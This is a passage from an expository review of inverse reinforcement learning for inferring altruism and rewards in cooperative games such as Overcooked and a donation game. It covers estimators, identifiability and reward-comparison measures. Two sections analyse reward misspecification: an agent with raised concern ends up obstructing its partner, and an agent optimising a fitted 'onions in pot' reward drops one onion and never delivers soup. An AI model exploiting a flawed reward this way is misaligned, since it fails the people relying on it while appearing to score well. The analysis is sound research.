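- They could halve Ben's and Cleo's intrinsic rewards. This repairs the prediction for Ana but spoils the predictions for Ben and Cleo, who would make more mistakes if they cared half as much.

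The theorem has some exceptions that the paper doesn't mention. If Ana's partners have no preferences, her λ doesn't affect what she does, so the researcher can't infer it from the recordings. And if every player is a pure rival with λ = −1, the researcher could add the same amount to everyone's reward whenever, say, the kitchen is clean. Each player's gain would be cancelled by the others' gains, so the intrinsic rewards would be uncertain by more than a constant. These cases are unusual, although pure rivalry is not especially rare.

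Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is also hard to check on real recordings, because researchers rarely know the players' exact policies or β and can't always choose who plays. They still recommend collecting data from several groups and using a statistical method to represent the remaining uncertainty.

### People who misjudge or dislike their partners

The theorem assumes that all players know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who know each other, and add that otherwise behaviour would change as people learned about their partners. The Washington participants were strangers to their partner. They probably guessed that the partner wanted soup, but not how much the partner wanted it.

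If a person is wrong about her partner's needs, a researcher can reach the opposite conclusion about her motives. Suppose Ana gives her partner's reward half the weight of her own but wrongly believes that Cleo needs onions as badly as Ben does. She gives away 27% to both. A researcher who has correctly inferred Cleo's needs from Cleo's own play solves b + 2λ = 1 and b + 0.5λ = 1, and gets λ = 0 and b = 1. These values make Ana appear to give no weight to her partners' rewards and to share only because she enjoys using the bridge.

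The model also uses a single λ for each person, whoever their partner is. If Ana likes Ben (λ = 0.5) but is indifferent to Cleo (λ = 0), she gives Cleo 12% of her onions. The researcher then infers λ = 0.67 and b = −0.33, so Ana seems to care more about her partners than she actually cares about either one, and to dislike using the bridge. There is good reason to expect this kind of error, because the Washington players shared more after their partner had helped them, which suggests their concern depended on what the partner had done.

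The rank condition requires partners who behave differently, but that is probably when people are most likely to treat them differently. A third partner would at least allow a check on whether one λ fits. If an onion is worth 1 to a third chef, Dan, and Ana has λ = 0.5 and b = 0, she should give him 18% of her onions. If she gives him 40%, a single λ doesn't explain her behaviour.

The proofs also assume that everyone has the same β, and a wrong β distorts λ as well as the scale of the rewards. Suppose Ben and Cleo are both selfish and play twice as consistently as the researcher assumes. The researcher's estimates of their rewards will be twice the true values and the estimate of Ana's λ will be half the true value, yet the model will still fit the data perfectly.

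A weighted sum with a fixed λ can't represent every kind of concern, such as that of someone who helps their partner only when the partner is losing. Villin and Dimitrakakis would like future models to let altruism depend on the state and on past actions. That would be more realistic, but researchers would have to infer more unknowns from the same recordings.

### Two ways to estimate the split

Villin and Dimitrakakis's estimators are both Bayesian, so they return a range of plausible rewards and altruism levels. They use recordings from all groups together and give Ana the same r and λ in every group she joins.

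The direct estimator tries different intrinsic rewards and altruism levels for everyone, computes the resulting quantal response equilibrium (QRE) for each group, and calculates how probable the recorded actions are under it. It averages over values of β because the researcher doesn't know the true one. Computing equilibria is slow, and the method's accuracy depends on how closely the players' behavior matches a QRE.

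The two-step estimator avoids computing equilibria. It first infers the players' policies from the recordings, without using any reward. Since the recordings are finite, it draws a sample of plausible policies for each group. It then scores each candidate set of rewards R by how close to optimal those policies would be under it:

P(R | policies) ∝ P(R) × e^(−c × gap)

The gap is zero if the policies are an equilibrium under R, and c sets how heavily the method penalises departures from one.

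Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two definitions of the gap. The QRE imitation gap measures how much any one player could gain by switching to their best policy while the others kept their policies unchanged. The policy stability gap measures how far each player's actual policy is from the Boltzmann policy implied by their current action values. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The method adds up each player's distances over all states and uses the total for the worst-fitting player.

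In the recordings, Ana gives Cleo 15% of the onions, while the explanation that she just likes the bridge predicts 27%. The divergence is about 0.04. With c = 100, this multiplies the plausibility of the explanation by e^(−4), or about 0.02. The stability gap is quick to calculate because it uses only the action values under the policies already inferred. In the benchmark below, the two-step estimator with this gap took about 6 minutes, compared with about 100 for the direct estimator.

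Both estimators need a prior for the intrinsic rewards, and the choice of prior matters more than one might expect from Theorem 1. Villin and Dimitrakakis show in the preprint's appendix that both methods performed poorly when the prior was very narrow or very wide. With an almost flat prior, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. They also found that estimates of altruism levels were more sensitive to the methods' settings than estimates of intrinsic rewards were.

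### Results with simulated players

The demonstrators in these experiments were all programs that followed QRE policies, had access to each other's rewards and each used one fixed λ. The tests therefore show how well the estimators work when the model of behaviour is right.

The main benchmark consisted of randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four players formed four different groups of three. Every method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four. Villin and Dimitrakakis scaled the errors so that random guessing scores 1:

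| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Two-step, QRE imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | – | 3.313 |

MAMQL (multi-agent marginal Q-learning) comes from *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, and multi-agent adversarial IRL comes from Yu and colleagues. Villin and Dimitrakakis gave both methods the two-part reward and the true β but didn't extend them to several groups, so the one-group column is the fairest comparison. In that column, the two-step method with the stability gap still has less than half of MAMQL's error.

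The errors are squared, which makes them hard to picture. If random guessing means picking a λ between −5 and 5, the best method's typical error was about 0.6 with four groups and about 2.4 with one. An error of 2.4 could make a selfish player look very generous or very hostile.

The direct estimator did surprisingly well with a single group, even though one group isn't supposed to be enough. It probably benefited from assuming exactly the rule that had generated the data, and from knowing that every intrinsic reward lay between 0 and 1, which rules out a lot of reward shaping. In four-player games, its results got worse as the number of trajectories grew, and Villin and Dimitrakakis suspect that equilibria become harder to fit to larger datasets. The groups for those games were drawn from six players, who can form 15 different groups of four. Using five groups helped the two-step method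 a great deal. Beyond that, each new group added information but left fewer trajectories for the others.

The second experiment used a small Overcooked-style kitchen with 3,420 states, where three chefs worked in pairs. One chef was intrinsically rewarded for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All three had altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so they were selfish or slightly hostile, and could block each other from the pot.

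Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 trajectories and then replaced one chef with an agent. The agent combined the inferred intrinsic rewards with a λ of the researchers' choice, from −8 to 8. The remaining chef pursued their own true intrinsic reward. The partner-value error compares how well this chef did with how well they would have done beside an agent that knew everyone's true rewards:

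| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error | Policy error | Partner-value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Two-step, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

Trained on recordings from all three pairs, the agent could be helpful, selfish or obstructive on request, even though the recorded chefs never helped on purpose. Behaviour cloning has no λ to adjust, so the cloned agent treated its partner as the chefs had treated theirs. This is a strong argument for inferring the reward in two parts when the aim is an agent more helpful than its demonstrators.

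The result is less impressive as a measurement of the chefs themselves. If random guessing again covers the range from −5 to 5, an altruism error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical error of at least 0.26 in λ, while the chefs' true levels spanned only 0.25. The estimates would therefore not reliably separate a selfish chef from a slightly hostile one, even with perfectly behaved simulated chefs and a thousand long recordings.

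Anyone reproducing these experiments should also check the meaning of β, because the paper seems inconsistent about it. In the formulas, a small β means random play. At the reported kitchen value of 0.05, a selfish chef would choose their best action at most about 1.65 times as often as their worst. But the paper says its prior, which favours small values of β, favours consistent players, so the code probably uses 1/β where the formulas use β.

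### How a kinder agent can do harm

When Villin and Dimitrakakis raised λ for the agent trained with MAMQL, its partner did no better, and in some cases did worse. The agent acted to increase the partner's inferred rewards, but those rewards poorly reflected the partner's actual goals.

A fitted reward can wrongly represent dislike of a partner as enjoyment. Suppose Ben's only goal is soup, but he mildly dislikes Ana and sometimes blocks her way. If the fit leaves out the dislike, it may instead include a reward for blocking people. The agent that replaces Ana can either prepare a soup for Ben to deliver, which is worth 1 to him and 0.4 to the agent, or keep walking into places where he can block it, which is worth 1.5 to Ben under the fitted reward.

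With λ = 0, the agent considers only its own reward of 0.4 and prepares the soup. With λ = 1, preparing the soup is worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and blocking Ben is worth 1.5, so the agent spends the round getting in Ben's way and Ben loses his soup. The agent switches once λ passes 0.8. A designer who looked only at the agent's settings would think it had become more considerate.

The combined reward can still predict the recorded behaviour, because Ben does block people. The error matters only when somebody separates the reward into its terms and changes one of the weights, so testing the agent at its original λ would miss it. A better test would be to raise λ in small steps and check that the partner's actual score rises too, although this works only if the score covers what the partner cares about.

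### Copying a team without separating motives

Much of the other work on IRL in shared tasks aims instead to produce an agent that works well with others. MAMQL, for example, assumes that each player has their own reward and follows a Boltzmann policy given what the others do. It learns action values for each player, averaged over the other players' actions, and then derives the player's reward from those values. The averaging reduces the problem to something close to single-agent IRL.

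*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* tested this on trained programs in three simulated tasks. In Overcooked, the agents earned 13.23 on average, compared with 24.3 for the demonstrators, 8.48 for the next-best method and 0.01 for behaviour cloning. In a four-way traffic junction, they earned 1.71, compared with 1.72 for the demonstrators. The recovered rewards were 3 to 300 times closer to the true ones than the competing methods' rewards were.

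These results don't conflict with MAMQL's poor performance above. In the MAMQL paper's version of Overcooked, both chefs earn 10 points whenever either delivers a soup, so their rewards are identical and contain no separate concern for the partner. The paper also lists its use of simulated demonstrators as a limitation, since people may have biases that a Boltzmann policy can't capture.

*Dec-AIRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) learned from human demonstrations. Four pairs of people sorted artificial onions from opposite sides of a conveyor, putting blemished ones in a bin and good ones back on the belt. Cameras recorded 40 rounds of ten onions each, which gave about 25,000 state-action pairs. Dec-AIRL uses adversarial IRL to infer one reward for the whole team. It differs from earlier methods mainly in that each member's policy depends only on what that member can see.

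A robot can't see an onion from the person's side, so a policy that relies on knowing the person's judgement may wrongly predict that they will throw the onion away when they have decided it is good and are putting it back. The robot and the person then reach for the same spot. Across 2,304 states of the task, Dec-AIRL's policy led to 27 clashes of this kind, compared with 96 and 153 for two methods that assume everyone sees the full state. In five sessions with a real robot arm and lab members, the robot and its partner removed 75% of the blemished onions, compared with 60% for the better of those two methods and 100% for a pair of people. The gap between 60% and 75% is only about one onion per session, because there were so few onions.

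A shared reward is a reasonable assumption for people sorting onions together, but it doesn't allow one person to care less than the other, so a worker's slacking would count as evidence about the team's goal. The clashes, however, are a reason for caution about the two-part model, which assumes that players know their partners' rewards and can see the whole state. A chef may not notice that the partner has run out of onions, and so can't show concern about it.

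In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni separate out a third motive, wanting to do a particular part of the job. Someone unloading a dishwasher with a robot may want all of it emptied but prefer to handle the glasses themselves. The team's reward is the sum of a task reward, the robot's own reward and the person's own reward. The person knows all three, and the robot has to infer only the person's own reward.

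This makes the problem much easier than Ana's, because the robot can subtract two known parts from the total. The method also fixes the weights in advance. It assumes that the person takes full account of the robot's reward, so if someone ignores the robot's difficulties, the robot will attribute their choices to a preference for certain objects. It also assumes that people expect the robot to respond in the best possible way.

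In simulated tidying tasks, the method worked best with simulated people whose behavior matched its assumptions, but an older method did better with those who were deliberately teaching. Zhao and colleagues then ran a pilot with five participants. By the third round, teams using the new method achieved 72% of the best possible reward, or 86% with an added incentive for the robot to seek information. The two comparison methods achieved 62% and 48%. Five participants are too few to establish how the methods rank, and the incentive didn't significantly improve results in the simulations.

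### Changing the partner on purpose

The information-seeking robot leaves the person a choice that gives evidence of their preferences. If the dishwasher contains three bowls and one cup, the robot can take a bowl first, so that the person's next move is evidence of whether they prefer cups to bowls. Taking the cup first would teach the robot nothing about this preference, because only bowls would remain.

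Kleine Büning and colleagues extend this idea to whole policies. Their learning agent announces a policy at the start of each episode, and a partner who knows the joint reward responds to it. Each announced policy puts the partner in a different environment, so a single agent can provide the variety that Villin and Dimitrakakis get from several partners. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the partner responds perfectly and the learner can create any transition probabilities, the partner's response to some policy determines the joint reward up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. They call the assumption about transitions very strong, and few real partners have that much control.

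Further experiments tested less powerful learners in a 7-by-7 maze, where the learner could open two doors at a time and a simulated partner moved a cart towards three rewards. After a few episodes with different policies, the learner cooperated much better than one that had seen only the partner's response to its initial policy. When the partner made mistakes, more recordings under the same policy helped somewhat, but recordings under new policies helped more. The experiments don't cover concern for others, because both agents have the same reward.

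The method could still improve a study of sharing. Instead of fitting rewards to a single round, the Washington researchers could have programmed the bot to collect every gift in one round and leave every gift untouched in another. When the gifts were left untouched, a player who likes using the bridge would keep leaving onions there, while a player who wants the partner to have soup would soon stop. Some players might also leave fewer onions because they felt snubbed, which would be hard to tell apart from stopping because the gifts didn't help. Telling players beforehand that the partner can't reach the bridge in that round would avoid this.

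## From fitted reward to the agent's policy

Reinforcement learning turns a fitted reward into behaviour by searching for the policy with the largest discounted total reward. How the agent handles an onion therefore depends on the discounted totals for whole paths, including rewards received after it puts the onion down.

### When a weight changes the policy

Suppose an agent is holding an onion three steps from the bridge and five steps from its pot. Cooking the onion gives a reward of 1, giving it away at the bridge gives a reward of w, and either action ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of cooking is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and that of giving is 0.9³ × w, or about 0.73w. Giving is better only if w is above 0.81.

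| w | Value of giving | Value of cooking | Onions given, best policy | Onions given, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.058 | 0.590 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.27 | 0.197 | 0.590 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 0.583 | 0.590 | 0% | 48% |
| 0.82 | 0.598 | 0.590 | 100% | 52% |

The first two weights are the values the Washington study fitted to White and Latino players for the partner holding an onion. One is more than three times the other, but both give the same best policy in this small example. Raising the weight from 0.80 to 0.82 changes the best policy from never sharing to always sharing.

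The threshold also depends on the kitchen's layout. In a second kitchen, where the pot is three steps away and the bridge five, w must exceed 1.23 for the agent to share. An agent with w = 1 therefore shares every onion in the first kitchen and none in the second.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves a general version of this. If two reward functions never differ by more than ε, the values of their best actions never differ by more than ε/(1 − γ), so values change smoothly with the reward. The best policy can still change abruptly, because when two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the reward can switch which one comes first. Xu focuses on language models, but the proof covers Markov decision processes in general. Xu also shows that adding a bonus for randomness removes the jumps, but the resulting policy sometimes picks the worse action. The last column of the table shows the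 same effect.

In the give-or-cook example, players gave away 16.1% of their onions, but an agent that maximises the fitted reward gives away none. A designer who wants the agent to share as often as the players did has to train it with the same amount of randomness assumed in the fit.

### What the sharing ratio measures

Oliveira and colleagues summarise each fitted reward with the sharing ratio. For a path τ with n steps, they first calculate its average reward:

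ART(τ) = (1/n) × Σ norm(r(s_t)), with the sum running over the steps t

Here norm rescales a reward to lie between 0 and 1, by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the difference between the maximum and the minimum. The ratio is then

SR = ART(sharing path) / ART(cooking path)

The rewards fitted to non-altruistic traces had the lowest ratio, followed by those fitted to White players, Latino players and altruistic traces. The paper shows the ratios only in a bar chart. Oliveira and colleagues explain that the two extreme agents don't score 0 and 1 because both paths include some of the same rewarded features, such as holding an onion. But a ratio of 1 means that the two paths have the same average reward, so the ratio can exceed 1, and one would expect it to do so for a reward fitted only to gifts.

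A benefit of the rescaling is that the published ratio stays the same if a constant is added to every state's reward, whereas a ratio of raw averages would change, as in the earlier example. But the zero point now depends on the lowest-rated state. Suppose a network's raw rewards range from 0 to 5 and average 2 along the sharing path and 4 along the cooking path. The rescaled averages are 0.4 and 0.8, a ratio of 0.5. If the network also assigns −5 to one state that neither path visits, the averages become 0.7 and 0.9 and the ratio rises to 0.78. This assumes that the minimum and maximum are taken over all states, which isn't specified in the paper.

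A more basic limitation is that the ratio is calculated for paths that someone has already chosen. It doesn't measure how often the trained agent takes the sharing path, although Oliveira and colleagues write that an agent with a higher ratio behaves more altruistically. Agents with ratios of 0.5 and 0.9 may both cook every onion if cooking has the larger discounted total reward for both. The ratio also leaves out the reward the agent collects after the onion lands.

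It isn't clear whose paths these were, because the paper's text says they came from the participants' traces, while the chart's caption describes them as the agents' own trajectories. The supplement illustrates the agents' behaviour in the cooking game with one path in which the Latino-trained agent leaves an onion on the bridge and one in which the White-trained agent cooks. A count over a few hundred onions would have been much more useful than these illustrations.

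### Six altered kitchens

To test whether the rewards generalise, Oliveira and colleagues applied them without refitting to six new layouts, made by moving the player, the onion store and the counters. Helping takes fewer steps than cooking in the original kitchen and layouts 1 to 3, about the same number in layout 5, and more in layouts 4 and 6. The reward learned from the Latino group produced the higher sharing ratio in every layout, and both groups' ratios were relatively high wherever helping took fewer steps.

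Neither the paper nor the 2023 version by Oliveira and colleagues gives the source of the paths for these layouts. No participant played in the new kitchens, so the paths can't be human traces. If the researchers drew a route to the bridge and a route to the pot, the test shows how the network rates new states but involves no new behaviour. If they trained a policy in each layout and recorded it, they would have needed examples of both sharing and cooking from each agent, but an agent that has learned to do only one gives no examples of the other.

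Part of the pattern across layouts follows from averaging over steps. Suppose each walking step has a rescaled reward of 0.4 and putting the onion down has a reward of 1 in either place. If reaching the bridge takes three steps and reaching the pot takes five, counting the put-down as the last step, the average rewards are 0.60 and 0.52, a ratio of 1.15. With the distances swapped, the ratio is 0.87. The rewards for giving and cooking are identical in both kitchens, so the ratio falls only because the walking distances change.

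The Latino-trained reward came first in all six layouts, but this is also weaker evidence than six independent successes would be, because the same two networks produced every comparison. If one network assigns a higher value to an onion on the bridge than the other does, it will probably do so wherever the bridge is.

Another problem is that the paper doesn't explain how the researchers fitted paths of different lengths into the four numbers of the path-to-the-stove input.

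### Keep or donate

Oliveira and colleagues then applied the fitted values to a game without a kitchen. An agent starts with 5 units of money and its partner with 2. At every step, each of them pays an expense of 1 unit (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (with probability 0.2). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the partner receives 2, with the interval and the agent's salary drawn at random. At each step the agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. An episode lasts 100 steps.

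The agent's reward at each step is

w × (1 if the partner has money) + (1 if the agent has money) − (1 if the agent has none)

The weight w is the value fitted for "other agent has onion" in the cooking game. It ranges from 0 for the non-altruistic agent to 1 for the fully altruistic one. The value of 1 for having money comes from "onions in pot" and is the same for all four agents. The researchers added the final penalty by hand to discourage running out of money.

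The agent earns only slightly more money than it spends. Its expenses average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 units a step, and its income averages 10 units every 8 steps, or 1.25 a step. It can therefore afford to give away about one unit every 20 steps, plus whatever it started with. The partner has the same expenses but an income of only 0.25 a step, so without help it has no money most of the time.

Both features are yes/no, so the reward is the same whether the agent has 1 unit or 30. Donating a unit doesn't reduce the agent's reward until the point when that unit would have been its last. The agent then loses 2 for each step it spends with nothing, because it gets a penalty of 1 instead of a reward of 1.

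Suppose a donation spares the partner one step without money, which is worth w. If the donation has a probability p of later causing the agent to spend one extra step without money, it is worth making when w > 2p, ignoring the discount. If the agent's shortage is certain but comes t steps later, the donation is worth making when w > 2γᵗ.

| Agent | w | Highest risk p at which it donates | Shortest delay t, γ = 0.9 | Shortest delay t, γ = 0.99 |
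|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | None | Never donates | Never donates |
| White-trained | 0.08 | 4% | 31 steps | 321 steps |
| Latino-trained | 0.27 | 13.5% | 20 steps | 200 steps |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 50% | 7 steps | 69 steps |

When the agent's own supply is safe, any positive weight is enough to make it donate, so an agent with w = 0.01 would donate as readily as one with w = 1. When money has nearly run out, none of the agents donates. With 3 units left and no payday soon, giving one away would shorten the agent's time with money by 0.84 of a step on average, which is more than even the fully altruistic agent would accept. The White-trained and Latino-trained agents choose differently only between these extremes, when money is scarce enough for the risk to lie between 4% and 13.5%.

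The table also shows that the agents' behavior depends heavily on the discount factor, which Oliveira and colleagues don't report for this game. At γ = 0.99, neither of the two middle agents would give away a unit it was certain to need later in a 100-step episode. At γ = 0.9, both would if the shortage were far enough in the future.

The researchers trained each agent for 100,000 episodes with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. The state consists of the two balances and omits the time since the last payday, so an agent with 4 units has to follow the same rule whether its next salary is one step away or nine.

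The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one, averaged over 100 episodes. In the example episodes, both tended to donate more when their own balance was high and the partner's had run out, which fits the calculation above. The paper again gives the results only in charts. In the supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that the main result held when they doubled the episode to 200 steps and when they changed the probability of a 2-unit expense to 0.1 or 0.3. Those changes in probability shift the agent's surplus of 0.05 units a step to a surplus of 0.15 or a deficit of 0.05.

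It would have been surprising if it hadn't. The two agents differ in a single number, and a short argument shows what a larger number must do. Let A be the discounted total that an agent collects from its own balance, and B the discounted time that its partner has money. Use 1 for the best policy at w = 0.08 and 2 for the best policy at w = 0.27. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

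A₁ + 0.08B₁ ≥ A₂ + 0.08B₂

A₂ + 0.27B₂ ≥ A₁ + 0.27B₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives 0.19 × (B₂ − B₁) ≥ 0, so B₂ is at least as large as B₁. As long as Q-learning finds the best policies, the partner of the agent with the larger weight has money for at least as much of the time, whatever the salaries and expenses are. This will usually mean more donations. The test could have ended in a tie, but the opposite result was very unlikely. It shows that the fitted numbers can shape an agent's behaviour in a new task, but it is very weak evidence that they still reflect what the players valued there, especially as nobody has yet compared the agents with people playing the same game.

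### A borrowed scale and a hand-made analogy

IRL does not determine the scale of a reward, but the scale matters once the researchers add a fixed penalty of −1 that is not part of the fitted reward.

Suppose the researchers had reported every fitted value ten times larger, so that having money is worth 10 and the partner's money is worth 0.8 or 2.7. The best policy in the cooking game would be the same. In the donation game, an empty step would reduce the agent's reward by 10 + 1 = 11, so the White-trained agent would accept a risk of up to 0.8/11, or 7.3%, and the Latino-trained agent up to 24.5%. With values ten times smaller than the published ones, the limits would be 0.7% and 2.5%. The Latino-trained agent remains the more generous, but the amount either agent gives depends on how the researchers' penalty compares with an arbitrary scale. The parameter variations changed the length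 of the game and the expenses, so they don't test the effect of this scale.

Oliveira and colleagues say they also chose by hand what an onion corresponds to. They treat onions as one example of a resource, so "other agent has onion" becomes "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" becomes "I have the resource".

The second half of the analogy is questionable because an onion in the pot is already being made into soup, and the player can no longer give it away. Money in the bank is more like an onion in the hand, which the reward function represents with the input "agent has onion". Using that input's value might have given a different ratio between the agent's own resource and the partner's. The donation game keeps only two numbers per group, one of which is the same for every group. It drops the other inputs and any interactions between features that the network had learned.

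### The partner used in training

Two agents can have the same reward and still behave differently because they trained beside different partners. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, write the transition function that the learning agent faces as an average over a population D of partners:

P_D(s′ | s, a) = average over partners π_p in D, and over their actions a_p, of P(s′ | s, a, a_p)

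The calculation for treating one partner as part of the environment extends to several partners. Suppose cooking an onion is worth 1 to the agent, and giving it away is worth 1.5 if the partner collects it and nothing otherwise. Giving is better if the partner collects more than two thirds of the gifts. With a partner who collects 90%, the agent learns to give every onion away. If half the training partners collect every gift and the other half collect none, a gift is worth 0.75 on average, so the agent learns to keep every onion. It keeps them even when it later meets a partner who would collect them all. To do better, it needs some memory of what the current partner has done.

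A designer can set how much weight an agent puts on its partner's interests, as Villin and Dimitrakakis did, but how many onions the agent gives away will still depend on the partners it trained with.

Overcooked became a standard test for this problem after Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced it to AI research in 2019. They trained agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. These agents did well with their copies but much worse with people, because they relied on a partner who moved exactly as they would. Agents trained beside a model of a human player, built from recorded games, did better with people. Ahmad and colleagues note that this approach needs a lot of costly human data, and much of the later work has aimed to avoid using such data.

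Self-play still has the same weakness. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game in which players see only part of what is happening. In one kitchen, self-play agents averaged 172 points with the partner they had trained with and 36 with a partner from a separate run of the same training. In another kitchen, the averages were 145 and −81.

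The same researchers asked language models to write a policy as a computer program, test it by pairing it with itself, and revise it. They told the models that the program would have to work with independently developed partners. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with their own partner and 191 with one from a separate run in the first kitchen, and 161 and 155 in the second. Coding agents had the best scores with unfamiliar partners in all six kitchens, although one model's programs fell from 209 to 120 in one of them. The self-play agents and the programs all played for the same team score, so a difference in reward can't explain the gap. However, these Overcooked partners were other programs, and people may be harder to work with.

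Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested their agents with people. They first trained several self-play agents across many randomly generated kitchens and saved copies from early, middle and late in training, so that the partners would differ in skill. They then trained a new agent with this whole group, again in varied kitchens, and had it predict the next state of the game as it played, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do.

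In two kitchens, 73 people played with this agent and five others. They scored highest with this agent and rated it the most adaptable, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. In 100 other kitchens that were new to every agent, the agents trained in a single kitchen failed when paired with other programs. If "no further training" for the Washington layouts meant that both the policy and the reward came unchanged from the original kitchen, there would be good reason to expect the policy to fail there too.

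*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports that practice with varied and imperfect partners helped an agent work with people in Overcooked. The study used the number of collisions between the agent and the person per delivery as a measure of poor coordination, and its agent had fewer.

Both chefs share one score in all this work, so none of it measures generosity. But it suggests that training the Washington agents with only one partner is a limitation. A policy trained beside the scripted bot may depend on the bot's timing. An agent that shares readily with the bot could share much less with a person who is slow to reach the bridge, even with the same reward function.

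### Accurate on the recordings, bad when optimised

A reward can also match every recording and still produce a bad policy. Among the Washington features, for example, "onions in pot" is a yes/no input with a high value in all four rewards. Because the reward depends on the current state, the agent collects that value at every step while the pot contains an onion. Suppose an agent trains on this feature alone for a whole round, with each such step worth 1. If it makes soup normally, the pot might contain onions for 30 of every 40 steps, so the agent would average 0.75 a step. It would get 1 a step by dropping in a single onion and never touching the pot again, but it would deliver no soup.

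Nothing in the traces would correct this, because they end when the onion lands and contain no deliveries. The problem doesn't arise if training episodes also end at that point, but it would appear once the agent played a full round.

Researchers often judge a fitted reward by its error on held-out recordings. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a low error only shows that the reward is accurate for the situations in those recordings, and that training an agent on the reward changes which situations occur. Suppose a reward is exactly right except in one corner of the kitchen, which it rates 2 too high. If the recorded players stood there for one step in a thousand, the average error on the recordings is 0.002. But the inflated reward can lead an agent to learn to stand there all the time, which makes the error 2 at every step.

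*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler case. A person prefers A to B and B to C, but the fitted reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its behavior looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the person's last choice.

They propose comparing reward functions directly, without training an agent. Their measure is called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), and the first step removes any potential shaping by adding a correction to each reward:

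C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the correction cancels it exactly. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions, so their scale doesn't matter either. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

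The choice of transitions turns out to matter a great deal. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which a moving point has to go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is the same as the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, which it rates above the goal. They compared it with rewards that algorithms had learned, and then trained new agents on each. Scores closer to zero are better:

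| Reward | Distance, expert's paths | Distance, expert and random paths | Score, original maze | Score, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | <0.001 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward on the expert's paths, yet it produced the worst agent. Adding paths from random wandering to the comparison revealed the difference, because some of them passed near the false goal.

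The adversarial IRL result is more worrying for a study like the Washington one. The policy trained alongside the reward scored −5.4, almost as good as an agent trained on the true reward, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable for the states its own policy visited and wrong elsewhere. So an agent trained from scratch on the Washington reward, as it would have to be in a new kitchen, might not move much like the players, even if the policies trained during the fit did.

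EPIC comes with a guarantee. If an agent follows the best policy for a fitted reward instead of the best policy for the true reward R, it loses at most

16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance and ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. K measures how well the chosen transitions cover what the two policies do. If a transition makes up one in 10,000 of the comparison data, but one of the policies is certain to make it at some step, K is at least 10,000. If the data don't include it at all, there is no guarantee. Demonstrations by competent players are poor comparison data for this reason, since they leave out most of the places where a badly trained agent might end up.

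Skalse and colleagues object that this bound measures the loss against the wrong thing. In a task where the best policy earns 101 and the worst earns 100, a loss of 1 is everything that was at stake, but it looks small beside the size of the rewards. They define a family of distances, STARC (standardised reward comparison), for which the loss from preferring one policy to another is at most

U × (best total − worst total) × distance

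with U a constant for the task. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance also means that some choice between policies will go badly. In a test with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

Calculating an error with either measure requires the true reward, but both measures could still be useful for the Washington study. A researcher could fit the Latino and White rewards several times from different random seeds and measure the distance between every pair, using transitions from human play mixed with random wandering. If two Latino rewards are as far apart as a Latino one and a White one, the fit hasn't found a difference between the groups. The researcher could then train new agents on each reward and have them play full rounds with several kinds of partner, to see whether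 they make soup at all and how many onions they give away.

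## Whether a fitted reward measures people's values

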